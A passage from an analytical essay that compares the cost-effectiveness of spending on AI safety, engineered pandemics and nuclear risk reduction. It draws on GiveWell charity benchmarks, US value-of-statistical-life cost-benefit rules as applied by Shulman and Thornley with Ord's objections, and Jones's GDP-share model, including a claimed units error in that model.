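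AI safety has no comparable measures to price. Nobody knows how many researchers, or how much testing or regulation, would remove 1% of the risk, because nobody has shown which methods would control systems much more capable than people. Cotra mentioned that people in AI find it hard to tell whether their work matters, or even whether it does good. So a low r for AI is as easy to defend as a high one.

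### Comparison with bed nets

GiveWell's recommended charities are the usual benchmark for donors who care about people alive now. *Our Top Charities* (2025) gives the average cost of saving a life with the money GiveWell directed from 2022 to 2024.

| Programme | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|
| Vitamin A supplements | $3,500 |
| Seasonal malaria medicine | $4,000 |
| Cash incentives for childhood vaccination | $4,500 |
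| Bed nets against malaria | $5,500 |

Lifland's figure of $4,500 per child saved is still about the middle of the range. If each child lives 60 more years, the range works out to about $60 to $90 per life-year.

The catastrophe victims in the earlier calculations lose fewer years. If Ord's AI risk all fell in the next ten years, as a 10% chance of extinction, the expected loss would be about 35 billion life-years among people alive today. Removing 1% of that risk would save 350 million. At $75 per life-year, AI safety would match the charities if it could do this for about $26 billion. If only 30% of takeovers kill everyone, the price would have to be below about $8 billion.

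The same calculation gives about $2.7 billion each for engineered pandemics and full-scale nuclear war, with the risks spread over the century. That is close to the $2.4 billion implied by Lifland's optimistic pandemic figure and about a hundredth of what Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed. Counting smaller pandemics would raise the acceptable price for biosecurity by an amount that depends on the project.

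GiveWell has much stronger evidence than exists for AI safety or pandemic prevention. It relies on many high-quality studies, some of them comparing people who received the medicine or nets with people who did not. A donor who compares a dozen rough guesses and funds whichever option looks best will tend to pick one whose estimate is too optimistic, because overestimated options are more likely to look best. Estimates for AI safety and pandemic prevention should be discounted for this, with a larger discount for AI because its range of defensible guesses is wider. At the 2026 budget, Wiblin's rule implies that the next doubling of AI safety spending, sustained for ten years, would cost about $18 billion and remove 1% of the risk. The break-even point with bed nets is $26 billion, less than twice that, so a modest discount would put bed nets ahead.

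## The government cost-benefit test

Governments in rich countries routinely pay several million dollars to save one of their own citizens. By that standard much more catastrophe prevention is worth funding, even at $1 million per life, a price that looks wasteful to a donor who can save a life for about $5,500 by paying for bed nets. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue in *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?* that the United States should spend far more on AI safety, pandemic prevention and nuclear risk reduction under rules its agencies already follow.

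### The value of a statistical life

Agencies put a money value on saving lives by estimating what people would pay to make their own deaths slightly less likely. Suppose 10,000 people each face a 1 in 10,000 risk of dying from some hazard this year, and each would pay $1,400 to eliminate that risk. Together they would pay $14 million to prevent, on average, one death, so the value of a statistical life (VSL) for this group is $14 million. The VSL doesn't measure what someone would pay to avoid certain death, which for most of them would presumably be everything they had.

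Economists can ask people what they would pay for safety, or they can observe what people do. Purchases of bike helmets, smoke alarms and airbags give some indication of how much buyers value safety. Wages do too. If a job carries an extra 1 in 10,000 risk of death each year and pays $1,400 more a year than a similar job without that risk, the implied VSL is again $14 million. Shulman and Thornley note that American agencies rely mainly on such wage studies, while European agencies tend to use surveys.

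The US Department of Transportation (DOT) adjusts its VSL each year for prices and real incomes. Its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, since updated) gives a current figure of $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. For 2021, the year Shulman and Thornley use, it was $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Department of Health and Human Services both had figures near $12 million that year.

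Federal agencies apply the same VSL to people of all ages. In 2024, the Consumer Product Safety Commission issued guidance that doubled the value for children in some of its analyses, to about $26 million. The commission announced in the Federal Register (2026) that it was withdrawing the guidance, partly because the evidence came from only four surveys and partly because the value would have halved on a child's 18th birthday. Agencies have also avoided lower values for old people since 2003, when the EPA caused a public outcry by using a "senior discount" in its analysis of an air pollution bill.

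Pandemics like COVID-19 mostly kill old people, so a government that gives an 80-year-old's life the same value as a child's will rank pandemic prevention higher against AI safety than a government that counts the years of life saved.

### The American rules in late 2026

In 1981 Ronald Reagan ordered agencies to regulate only if the potential benefits to society outweighed the potential costs. Bill Clinton replaced Reagan's order in 1993 with one that still governs federal rulemaking and also covers benefits that are hard to quantify, according to *EPA’s new way of evaluating pollution rules hands deregulators a sledgehammer* (McCabe, 2026). The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) explains in Circular A-4 how agencies should do the analysis.

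Under the 2003 version of OMB's Circular A-4, agencies discount future benefits at 3% and 7% a year and focus on effects on American citizens and residents. In November 2023, OMB lowered the default rate to 2% and recommended a global point of view, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. Columbia Law School's *Office of Management and Budget (OMB) Revisions to Circular A-4* describes the change in scope more cautiously, as guidance on when agencies may consider effects abroad.

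The 2023 version lasted little more than a year. On 31 January 2025, Donald Trump ordered OMB's director to revoke it and reinstate the 2003 text (White House, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*, 2025). Susan Dudley, who once led the office that reviews federal regulations, called this "the right thing to do" (E&E News, *Trump’s 10-for-1 regs order jettisons rulemaking revamp*). Critics of regulation had disliked the 2023 changes because they generally made cost-benefit analysis more favourable to new rules (Shapiro, *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis*).

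The return to the 2003 version makes the test harder for all three fields. It restores the higher discount rates and counts only Americans in the main calculation, which excludes most of the people a programme would save. A programme that saves 5 million people worldwide saves only about 180,000 Americans.

Circular A-4 also may not be the right document for a spending programme. OMB explained in 2023 that Circular A-94 covers federal investments. The annual update to Circular A-94 doesn't settle the matter, because OMB (2026) states that the update's rates do not apply to cost-benefit analysis of public investment. Shulman and Thornley use the rates for regulations, including the highest one.

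The distinction between spending and regulation could affect AI safety more than biosecurity. Governments can buy masks and vaccines, but some of the main proposals for AI are rules for companies, such as compulsory testing. Under the same 2025 order, agencies must identify ten existing rules to revoke for every new one. National Law Review's *DOT Issues Final Rule to Reinstate and Expand Agency Enforcement* (2026) reports that DOT added this requirement to its procedures in April 2026, along with a requirement for either a cost-benefit analysis or a reasoned explanation of why none is needed.

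Agencies don't always quantify costs and benefits. OMB reviewed 30 major rules in fiscal year 2023, not counting those that only move federal money between recipients, and 36.7% of them did not quantify either costs or benefits, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Managing Uncertainty in Benefit-Cost Analysis*. In January 2026 the EPA stopped putting a money value on some of the health benefits of cleaner air, arguing that its estimates had conveyed more certainty than the evidence warranted, according to Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026). Officials who distrust estimates for air pollution, which researchers have studied for decades, are unlikely to accept a guess about the chance of an AI disaster.

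The requirement is still in force but disputed. Speck's *Leiserson & Bryant* (November 2026) relays an argument by two scholars at the Tax Law Center that tax and transfer rules should be exempt.

### Shulman and Thornley's calculation

Shulman and Thornley start from Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and full-scale nuclear war. Treating the three as independent, they calculate the chance of at least one catastrophe in the next hundred years:

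1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) ≈ 17%

If the risk is the same in every decade, that comes to about 1.85% over the next ten years. Such a catastrophe would kill at least 5 billion people, and the world population should stay below 9 billion until 2035, so each person would have at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying in it. After allowing for the 6.45% of Americans who will die of something else first, an American's risk of dying this way within the decade is about 1%, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

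They then describe a programme for the US government. The government would buy better protective equipment, develop prototype vaccines for the virus families most likely to cause pandemics, make laboratories safer and monitor wastewater for new germs. On nuclear weapons, they recommend measures such as taking land-based missiles off hair-trigger alert, keeping AI out of the systems that control nuclear weapons and giving international inspectors more capacity. For AI, the government would fund research on how to make powerful systems do what people intend, how those systems work internally and how to govern their development.

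They assume that ten years of this would cost less than $400 billion and lower the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. The value to Americans is

0.1 pp × 5/9 ≈ 0.055 pp less risk of death for each American

0.055 pp × 330 million people = 181,500 lives

181,500 × $7 million = $1.27 trillion

$1.27 trillion / 1.07^10 = $646 billion

The last step is to discount the benefit at 7% for ten years, as if the government paid the full cost at the start and got nothing until the end. The benefit-cost ratio is then about 1.6.

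To exclude people not yet born, Shulman and Thornley estimate that Americans alive in 2025 would account for about 80% of the American life-years saved by preventing a catastrophe in 2035. They therefore count 80% of the $646 billion benefit, or $517 billion, so the programme still passes when only the present generation counts, with a benefit-cost ratio of about 1.3. This adjustment is slightly too strict, because it applies a share of life-years to a sum in which every life has the same value, regardless of age. If 6.45% of the 330 million Americans die of other causes before 2035, about 309 million remain, and their share of the benefit is about $604 billion.

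The size of the benefit depends on the cut, the VSL and the discount rate. The 17% and 1% figures are not used in the calculation and only help a reader judge whether a cut of 0.1 percentage points is plausible. The next table varies the VSL and the discount rate, keeping the cut at 0.1 points and the cost at $400 billion.

| VSL | Discount rate | Value of the cut | Benefit-cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
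| $7 million (bottom of DOT's 2021 range) | 7% | $646 billion | 1.6 |
| $7 million | 3% | $945 billion | 2.4 |
| $14.2 million (DOT's current figure) | 7% | $1.31 trillion | 3.3 |
| $14.2 million | 3% | $1.92 trillion | 4.8 |
| $14.2 million | 2% (revoked 2023 guidance) | $2.11 trillion | 5.3 |

With DOT's current VSL, the programme passes at either of the discount rates now in use, so the change in discount rules since 2025 does not affect whether it passes. Going back to 2% would make the benefit only about a tenth higher than it is at 3%.

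Health officials often value years of healthy life instead of whole lives. At $100,000 per year, Shulman and Thornley find that the 0.1-point cut is worth about $412 billion, which barely covers the cost. At $50,000, a threshold American researchers have cited since the 1990s, the cut would be worth half as much and the programme as a whole would fail the test. They believe many of the separate measures would still pass.

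The VSL could be too low for these deaths. The EPA and the British Treasury have each recommended a higher value for cancer deaths than for accidental deaths, because cancer is a worse way to die, and Shulman and Thornley suggest that the same applies to engineered plagues and nuclear winter. They also leave out people killed by catastrophes with fewer than 5 billion deaths. Using a higher VSL or counting those people would raise the benefit.

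A programme can pass this test and still save far fewer lives per dollar than bed nets. The 0.1-point cut saves at least 5 million people worldwide, so $400 billion works out to $80,000 per life, about fifteen times the cost of saving a life with nets. A government that values each of its citizens' lives at $7 million has good reason to fund the programme, but a donor who cares equally about living people in every country doesn't, unless some parts of it save far more lives per dollar than the average.

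### Ord's objection

When Shulman and Thornley circulated a draft, Toby Ord objected that the case was weaker than it looked. He argued that a careful analyst would divide the programme by field and by successive amounts of money, and fund only the parts that pass. If benefits average only 1.6 times costs, a good number of the parts probably fail. Ord also thought that officials disapprove of large spending decisions that depend on speculative estimates, and that a programme that only just passed would never be a high priority.

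The case is also weaker outside the United States. Britain has about a fifth of the American population, so it would get about a fifth of the benefit. The British government values a life at about £2 million, which Ord put at roughly a fifth of the American figure. The ratio for Britain would therefore be about 25 times lower, falling from 1.6 to 0.06.

Thornley replied that the main calculation was cautious at every step. He and Shulman rounded the itemised costs up from $319.6 billion to $400 billion, and used the lowest value of a statistical life, the highest discount rate and the least favourable timing. He added that an unbiased estimate, even a speculative one, is as likely to be too low as too high. He suggested that smaller countries share the cost, and cited the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which the United States had reason to adopt alone and more reason to adopt with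 others. Ord answered that countries often fail to reach agreements even when all would gain.

After the exchange, Shulman and Thornley added a less cautious estimate. They think a cut of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic than 0.1, which raises the ratio above 5. Using DOT's main VSL for 2021 and a 3% discount rate raises it above 20. For Britain acting alone, the ratio is divided by 25, which leaves only about 0.8.

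Most of this increase comes from the assumption about how much the programme achieves, and a reduction of 0.5 points is hard to reconcile with the risk estimates Shulman and Thornley start from. On Ord's figures, the chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics is only about 0.3% per decade. If the programme eliminated that risk, it would still have to remove another 0.2 points from AI and nuclear war. Their combined ten-year risk is about 1.56%, so the programme would have to cut it by about an eighth with the $20 billion set aside for both. The pandemic figure is too low for this purpose because it counts only existential catastrophes. But even if the right figure is twice as high, the programme would have to halve the risk from pandemics and also cut the other two risks by about an eighth.

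A cut of 0.1 points is easier to defend, since it is about 5% of the ten-year risk, but the argument for it is still weak. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a huge set of worlds like this one, with likelier worlds appearing more often, and claim that the programme would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. That explains what the number means but gives no evidence that it is right. They acknowledge that experts disagree about the effects of the nuclear measures. Thornley's point about unbiased estimates is correct, but guesses by people who want more spending on a problem are likely to be biased.

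### What each field has to achieve

Shulman and Thornley give a cost breakdown in a note, which makes it possible to divide the programme as Ord suggests. They take the pandemic measures from the Biden administration's 2023 budget, which asked for $88.2 billion over five years, and assume the same amount for the next five. A Nucleic Acid Observatory, the wastewater monitoring network, would cost $18.4 billion to set up and $10.4 billion a year to run. Raising the budget of the Biological Weapons Convention to $80 million a year would cost $0.8 billion over the decade. The total for biosecurity is $299.6 billion. Nuclear measures are unlikely to cost more than $10 billion, and AI safety might cost up to $10 billion.

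If a 0.1-point cut is worth $646 billion, each field breaks even when

required cut in percentage points = cost / $6,460 billion

The last column of the table compares this with each field's risk over the next ten years. Spreading Ord's figures evenly over the century gives a ten-year risk of 1.05% for AI, 0.30% for engineered pandemics and 0.51% for nuclear war.

| Measure | Cost over ten years | Cut needed to break even | Share of the field's ten-year risk |
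|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | $10 billion | 0.0015 pp | 0.15% |
| Nuclear risk reduction | $10 billion | 0.0015 pp | 0.3% |
| All biosecurity | $299.6 billion | 0.046 pp | 15% |
| of which pandemic budget | $176.4 billion | 0.027 pp | 9% |
| of which Nucleic Acid Observatory | $122.4 billion | 0.019 pp | 6% |
| of which Biological Weapons Convention | $0.8 billion | 0.0001 pp | 0.04% |

If only Americans alive today count and the benefit is $517 billion, every risk reduction needed to pass the test rises by a quarter. AI safety work then has to remove about 0.19% of AI risk, and biosecurity work about 19% of pandemic risk.

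To pass the test, AI safety spending needs to remove only a hundredth of the share of its risk that biosecurity spending does, in large part because it costs a thirtieth as much. It could still fail to remove even the required 0.15%. The old 80,000 Hours rule of thumb, that each doubling of spending removes 1% of the risk, gives a rough check. Spending $10 billion over ten years would add $1 billion a year to the $1.85 billion that private donors may give in 2026. That is a little over half a doubling, which would remove about 0.6% of the risk, or four times what the test requires.

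AI safety used to pass the test by a wider margin. Shulman and Thornley put spending on catastrophic AI risk at under $100 million a year. From that base, the same $1 billion a year would be about three and a half doublings and remove 3.5% of the risk. Private funding has since made the case for government spending less clear, though it still passes under the rule.

If only 30% of takeovers kill everyone and the rest kill nobody, AI safety has to remove about 0.27% of the risk of takeover to pass the test. The rule of thumb predicts a little over twice that reduction, so AI safety still passes.

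The nuclear figure is probably too high for a government that counts only its own citizens. Shulman and Thornley assume that everyone in the world has the same chance of dying in a catastrophe. In a full-scale war between the United States and Russia, Americans would be among the targets, and their chance of dying would be well above 5 in 9. If that chance were 90%, the nuclear measures would need to remove 0.2% of the risk instead of 0.3%.

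### The case from COVID-19

Biosecurity looks expensive in the table because the table gives it credit only for preventing the deaths of billions. Shulman and Thornley make a separate argument for it that needs no forecast of an unprecedented event. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that COVID-19 would cost the United States $16 trillion. If the government could lower the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points, the saving would be

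$16 trillion × 0.2% = $32 billion a year

and the biosecurity measures cost about $30 billion a year. Shulman and Thornley take pandemics this bad to come about once a century, which is a chance of 1% a year, so the measures would have to prevent a fifth of them. They think that this "seems easily achievable".

By the government's own method, the $16 trillion estimate is probably not too high. Cutler and Summers assumed 625,000 American deaths, and the confirmed total has since passed 1.2 million. At DOT's current VSL, those deaths alone come to $17 trillion. Valuing life-years instead gives a much lower figure. If each victim lost 12 years and a year is worth $100,000, the deaths come to about $1.4 trillion, and a 0.2-percentage-point cut in the yearly risk is worth only about $3 billion a year before economic losses. Most of the case for biosecurity would then rest on the harm a pandemic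 does to work, schooling and health care.

The measures also might not prevent a fifth of pandemics. An American monitoring network can't stop an outbreak that begins in a country without one, though it would give earlier warning. If the World Bank is right that better health systems worldwide would prevent a fifth of pandemics, the United States could pay for all of those systems and get back at least nine times what it spent. That would be better value than the package Shulman and Thornley recommend, and it would also pass a cost-benefit test in Britain if British losses were even a fifth as large as American ones.

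The benefits of preventing large and small pandemics can be added together, because the same masks and monitors work against both. Removing 1% of the ten-year risk from engineered pandemics is worth about $20 billion to Americans, and preventing 1% of pandemics like COVID-19 for ten years is worth about $16 billion. The total is rough because the second figure is not discounted. If biosecurity lowers both risks by the same proportion, it breaks even with a reduction of about 8%, instead of the 15% needed when counting only engineered pandemics.

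AI safety spending needs only a tiny effect to pass the test, but there is no record of it having any effect. Biosecurity spending needs a large effect, which officials can at least compare with a past pandemic and with tests of masks, vaccines and monitoring. An official who wants evidence that would survive a court challenge would therefore find the biosecurity argument much easier to defend. The AI argument would be easier if the official accepts expert guesses, because AI safety would fail the test only if those guesses were off by more than a factor of four.

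### From a test to a ranking

A cost-benefit test gives a yes or a no for each programme. In principle, a government should fund every programme that passes, because each is worth more to citizens than it costs them, and their ranking then doesn't matter. The next table illustrates this, assuming that biosecurity cuts both kinds of pandemic risk by 20% and that AI safety cuts AI risk by 0.6%, as the rule of thumb implies. The 0.5% for nuclear work is an invented figure.

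| Programme | Cost | Benefit to Americans | Benefit-cost ratio | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | $10 billion | $42 billion | 4.2 | $32 billion |
| Biosecurity | $300 billion | $713 billion | 2.4 | $413 billion |
| Nuclear risk reduction | $10 billion | $17 billion | 1.7 | $7 billion |

All three pass the cost-benefit test. If the government could fund only one and had no budget limit, it should choose biosecurity, which leaves citizens $413 billion better off. That gain is so large because biosecurity is thirty times as big, and AI safety does best per dollar spent.

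With a fixed budget, the government has to rank programmes as well as test them, because money spent on one is not available for another. It should fund the programme with the highest benefit-cost ratio first and work down until the money runs out. With $310 billion, it would fund AI safety and biosecurity but not the nuclear work, even though the nuclear work passes the test. With $100 billion, it would fund AI safety and then the best parts of the biosecurity package, which might well have higher ratios than AI safety. The $0.8 billion treaty budget for biological weapons would pass if it removed just 0.04% of the pandemic risk.

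The order in the table is easy to reverse. AI safety leads only if its $10 billion removes more than about 0.35% of the risk from AI, and the evidence for 0.6%, a rule of thumb from around 2017, is weak. If only 30% of takeovers are deadly, AI's benefit falls to about $23 billion and its benefit-cost ratio to 2.3, level with biosecurity's. The lowest VSL and the highest discount rate also favour biosecurity, because the COVID-19 part of its benefit doesn't depend on them. At DOT's current VSL and a 3% discount rate, AI's ratio would be about 12 and biosecurity's about 5.

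### Where the policy departs from a longtermist one

Shulman and Thornley compare a government that funds whatever passes the test with a longtermist government, which treats the loss of future generations as an overwhelming moral loss. They say the longtermist government would keep spending on catastrophe prevention after the benefits to living citizens had fallen below the cost. It would also care less about nuclear war, and it would build refuges.

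Nuclear work does better on the cost-benefit test than in a ranking by existential risk, because the test also counts wars that humanity would recover from. Removing 1% of the ten-year risk from AI is worth about $68 billion to Americans, and removing 1% of the nuclear risk is worth about $33 billion. The ratio is about 2 to 1, whereas Ord's estimate of existential risk is 100 times as high for AI as for nuclear war. With the same budget, a longtermist government would move money from nuclear work to AI and pandemic projects that fail the ordinary test.

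Refuges, the clearest case of a pure longtermist good, fail the test because they would save so few of today's citizens.

Shulman and Thornley argue that longtermists lose little by accepting the ordinary cost-benefit test. Most of the best projects for preventing extinction are also cheap ways to save living people, so governments using the test would fund them anyway. Projects that fail the test reduce the risk less per dollar, and less still once the better projects are in place. Suppose an engineered germ has a 10% chance of infecting more than 1,000 people this decade, and a 10% chance of ending civilisation if it does. The total risk of civilisation ending this way is 1%. Safer research would halve the first chance, and a monitoring network would halve the second. Either measure alone removes half a percentage point, but whichever is added later removes only a quarter of a point.

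That example helps them less than it seems to. The second measure still halves the remaining risk, so a government that stops after the first leaves twice as much risk as it needs to. How much safety the longtermist gives up depends on how fast returns fall and how much more a longtermist government would spend.

The claim that a test-driven policy reduces existential risk by "almost as much" as a longtermist one fails under the rule of thumb for AI. Under that rule, each doubling of spending removes 1% of the risk, which is worth $68 billion to Americans over the decade. Going from $5 billion to $10 billion a year costs an extra $50 billion over ten years, so it passes the test. Going from $10 billion to $20 billion costs an extra $100 billion, so it fails. A government that follows the test would therefore stop at about $10 billion a year. Raising spending to that level from the present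 $1.85 billion would remove about 2.4% of the risk from AI. A longtermist government that spent $100 billion a year would remove another 3.3%, which is more than the entire reduction under the test.

Shulman and Thornley could reply that both numbers are small and that nobody could spend $100 billion a year well on AI safety, and they are probably right about the spending. But if money can remove so little of the risk, the ordinary policy also leaves nearly all of it in place, and their comparison should do little to reassure a longtermist. The claim is more plausible if a few inexpensive measures would remove most of the danger, because a government applying the test would fund all of them.

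Ord expected a wider gap for a different reason. If only the best parts of the programme pass the test, governments will fund less than Shulman and Thornley propose, leaving more for longtermist arguments to add. He also objected to their phrase "democratically unacceptable" for policies that impose heavy costs on living people for tiny cuts in existential risk. He agreed that such policies could not survive an election, but saw nothing undemocratic in asking leaders to care about future generations. Thornley accepted this point, and said that advocates should try to persuade citizens to care more about future generations and that governments should then spend what citizens are willing to pay.

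Cost-benefit analysis can include what people would pay for the sake of their moral commitments, and Shulman and Thornley hope to fund refuges this way. American agencies have occasionally counted such amounts. The Department of Justice once justified rules on access for disabled people partly by what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible. If Americans would give an average of $5 a year to improve humanity's long-term prospects, that would justify spending $1.65 billion a year, which Shulman and Thornley think is enough to build extensive refuges.

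There is some evidence that people could come to care about humanity's long-term future. In one survey, 23% of respondents judged human extinction to be uniquely bad compared with a disaster that kills nearly everyone. The share rose to 50% when the researchers prompted people to think about the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked them to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. But respondents only had to answer a question, not pay $5. Including such payments also changes what the test measures, since the money would come from living people but most of the lives it protected would be those of people not yet born.

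## How much of national income each risk would justify

Economists can ask how much a society should ideally spend to reduce a risk, instead of testing a programme at a fixed price. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) answered this for AI as a share of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year. His main case gives no weight to future generations, so his method suits a comparison that counts only people alive today, and it can be applied to risks other than AI.

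### One person's choice

The model follows one representative person who divides an income between consumption and safety. At the end of a period, ten years in the main case, a catastrophe either kills everyone or doesn't. The person chooses the safety spending x that makes this sum as large as possible:

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V

Here u(c) is the satisfaction from consuming c now, δ(x) is the chance of extinction after spending x, and V is the value of the rest of the person's life. The factor β makes later years count slightly less, by 1% a year. More safety spending lowers the first term and raises the chance of getting the second. The best amount is where the last dollar costs as much satisfaction as the safety it buys is worth. Economists call this the first-order condition, and Jones rearranges it into

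s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

where s is the share of income that goes to safety. The effectiveness of spending, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The risk itself is δ, and v is the value of remaining life in years of present consumption. At $10 million per life and consumption of about $56,000 a year, v is about 180. With 0.01 for effectiveness and a risk of 1%, the right side comes to 1.8%.

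Effectiveness changes as spending grows, so the full model needs a curve. If people spend n years' worth of GDP in total, the remaining risk is

δ = δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ × (1 − ξ)ⁿ]

The starting risk δ₀ is 1% in the baseline. Spending can remove a share φ of that risk, and spending one year's GDP would remove a share ξ of the removable part. Both shares are guesses, set at 50% in the baseline. Extra money also adds less satisfaction as people get richer, so a dollar matters four times as much to someone with half the income.

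| Case | Best spending, share of GDP each year | Risk left |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, 1% risk | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable part | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| Catastrophe comes in 20 years, not 10 | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| One future generation counts as well | 29.5% | 0.56% |

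Jones also solved the model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random, letting the risk range from 0% to 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. Spending nothing is best when even the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety, because the risk is tiny or money does little to reduce it. In his examples, this happens when the risk is 0.1%, or when either φ or ξ is one-fifth of its baseline value.

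A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude) asked what the paper assumes about risk reduction per dollar, and worried that spending $100 billion a year could increase the risk. People in the field already accuse one another of increasing it. The paper's model leaves out this possibility, because it assumes that spending either reduces the risk or has no effect.

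### A problem with the units

These shares are too high for the inputs that produce them. In slides from August 2025, Jones describes the baseline as one in which spending a year's GDP lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%. A year's GDP is about $85,000 per American, but at $10 million per life, a cut of 0.25 percentage points is worth only $25,000 to each of them. Yet the model's recommended spending is 15.8% of GDP for ten years, or $134,000 each, when removing the entire 1% risk would be worth only $100,000.

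The cause seems to be the length of the period. The equation counts income in ten-year units but enters the value of remaining life as 180, which is in single years and should be 18. Keeping the 180, less a quarter for the ten years of life that will have passed, exactly reproduces the published figures of 15.8% and 8.3%. With 18, the first dollar spent against a 1% risk returns 42 cents, and the best spending in the baseline is zero.

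The correction has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten. So a 10% chance that everyone dies within ten years would justify spending 15.8% of GDP, and a 5% chance would justify 8.3%. On the baseline assumptions about effectiveness, spending becomes worthwhile at a risk of about 2.4%. The quick estimate of 1.8% falls to about 0.18%, and the average over the random runs is too high for the same reason. The model also treats all of GDP as consumption, which raises the value of a life relative to income by about half. The calculations below keep that assumption.

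Gilson (2026) reported for Stanford's business school in January that Jones still put the right figure at 1% of American GDP or more, over $310 billion a year. Justifying that much now requires a larger risk or more effective spending. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers whose median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Reading those answers as the chance of dying within a decade would still justify an enormous budget. But the questions covered longer periods, and some included futures in which people survive but are disempowered. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) adds that such work assumes a misaligned superintelligence would harm people.

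### The COVID-19 comparison

Jones also compares AI risk with the Covid-19 pandemic. The United States lost nearly 4% of GDP because people and governments cut back economic activity in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk of death from AI over the next decade or two is at least as high. If a 0.3% risk justified giving up 4% of GDP, the AI risk should justify giving up a similar share.

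Jones concedes that the pandemic was short and that there is little sense that 4% was the right amount. The length matters because a 4% loss in one year, spread over a decade, is 0.4% a year, about a twentieth of his 8.1% average. People also cut back while the disease was killing others around them, and much of what they did protected them directly. Money for AI safety protects everyone, including those who pay nothing, against something that hasn't happened.

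The comparison could also be too cautious. The 0.3% is the toll after the shutdowns, which presumably prevented some deaths, and an AI catastrophe would take far more years of life from the average victim than COVID-19 did. In 2020 Jones and two colleagues estimated that, assuming a mortality rate of 0.44%, Americans would have given up 28% of a year's GDP to avoid the pandemic altogether, which is seven times what they lost.

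The same reasoning applies to pandemics. An engineered pandemic with a 0.3% chance of killing everyone within ten years carries the same risk of death as an equally likely AI catastrophe, and there is a closer precedent for spending to prevent it.

### The same equation for pandemics

Ord's 3% chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics comes to about 0.3% per decade. Jones doesn't apply his model to pandemics, though he remarks that it would suit other risks. Putting 0.3% into his exact equation, and leaving every other input alone, gives 2.7% of GDP a year. Below a risk of about 0.24% the answer is zero. (His simplified test for when to spend nothing would wrongly give zero at 0.3% too.)

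AI's risk is 3.3 times as high in this comparison, but its budget is 5.9 times as large. Spending isn't proportional to risk, because the first dollar has to beat a dollar of ordinary consumption. At a 1% risk the first dollar returns $4.23 in the published equation, so there is a long way to go before returns fall to a dollar. At 0.3% it returns $1.27, and a little spending uses up the difference. Close to the baseline,

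best share of GDP ≈ 11% × ln(risk / 0.24%)

so each doubling of the risk adds about 7.5 percentage points of GDP, whether the doubling is from 0.5% to 1% or from 1% to 2%. The correction for units moves the threshold from 0.24% to 2.4% and keeps the shape.

There is no reason to think that money works equally well in both fields. The next table shows the results if it works better against pandemics, with Jones's φ, ξ or both raised from 50% to 80%. The corrected returns are a tenth of the published ones.

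| Danger and assumptions | First dollar returns, as published | First dollar returns, corrected | Best share of GDP, as published |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, 1% risk, baseline | $4.23 | $0.42 | 15.8% |
| Pandemics, 0.3% risk, baseline | $1.27 | $0.13 | 2.7% |
| Pandemics, 80% of the risk removable | $2.03 | $0.20 | 7.9% |
| Pandemics, a year's GDP removes 80% of the removable part | $2.95 | $0.29 | 6.0% |
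| Pandemics, both | $4.72 | $0.47 | 8.5% |

In the published equation, better odds of success triple the pandemic budget, from 2.7% to 8.5% of GDP. That can exceed the AI budget if spending reduces AI risk less than the baseline assumes (the AI budget is 5.9% when only a fifth of the risk is removable). The pandemic budget can't reach the baseline AI budget of 15.8%, because the equation never gives more than 10.7% of GDP to a 0.3% risk, however effective the spending. In the last row, the first dollar does more against pandemics than against AI, although the best pandemic budget is only about half the AI budget. In that case, a government that has spent little on either should start with pandemics and end up spending more on AI.

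With the units corrected, no row in the table justifies any spending. This reflects the guess about effectiveness more than the size of the dangers. Shulman and Thornley assume that $400 billion, about 1.3% of a year's American GDP, lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. In Jones's baseline, the same money would lower a 1% risk by less than 0.005 percentage points. Either their estimate is far too optimistic or his is far too pessimistic, and neither is based on evidence.

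Figures from the government test can replace Jones's guess. In that test, $300 billion of biosecurity spending is assumed to remove 20% of the pandemic risk, and $10 billion of AI safety spending is assumed to remove 0.6% of the AI risk. The table fits Jones's curve to those figures, with the units corrected and still assuming that half of each risk can be removed. The last row uses the old 80,000 Hours rule of thumb instead.

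| How well money works | AI, 1% risk | Engineered pandemics, 0.3% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Jones's baseline, corrected | 0 | 0 |
| Jones's curve, fitted to the costed programmes | 0.83% of GDP | 0.43% of GDP |
| Every doubling removes 1% of the risk | 0.18% of GDP | 0.05% of GDP |

Under the doubling rule, the best budget is proportional to the risk. The same rule gave a lower figure for AI in the government test, about $10 billion a year, because that test used a lower value of life, a higher discount rate and a smaller chance of dying. On Jones's curve, each extra billion dollars reduces risk nearly as much as the one before, until most of the removable risk is gone. That may be roughly true of masks, since a second warehouse protects about as many people as the first. It is harder to believe of AI research, which can run out of good ideas or people to pursue them. Someone who trusts the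 curve for pandemics and the doubling rule for AI would spend more than twice as much on pandemics. But even 0.18% of GDP is tens of billions of dollars a year, many times what AI safety gets now, so Jones's broader claim of underinvestment still holds.

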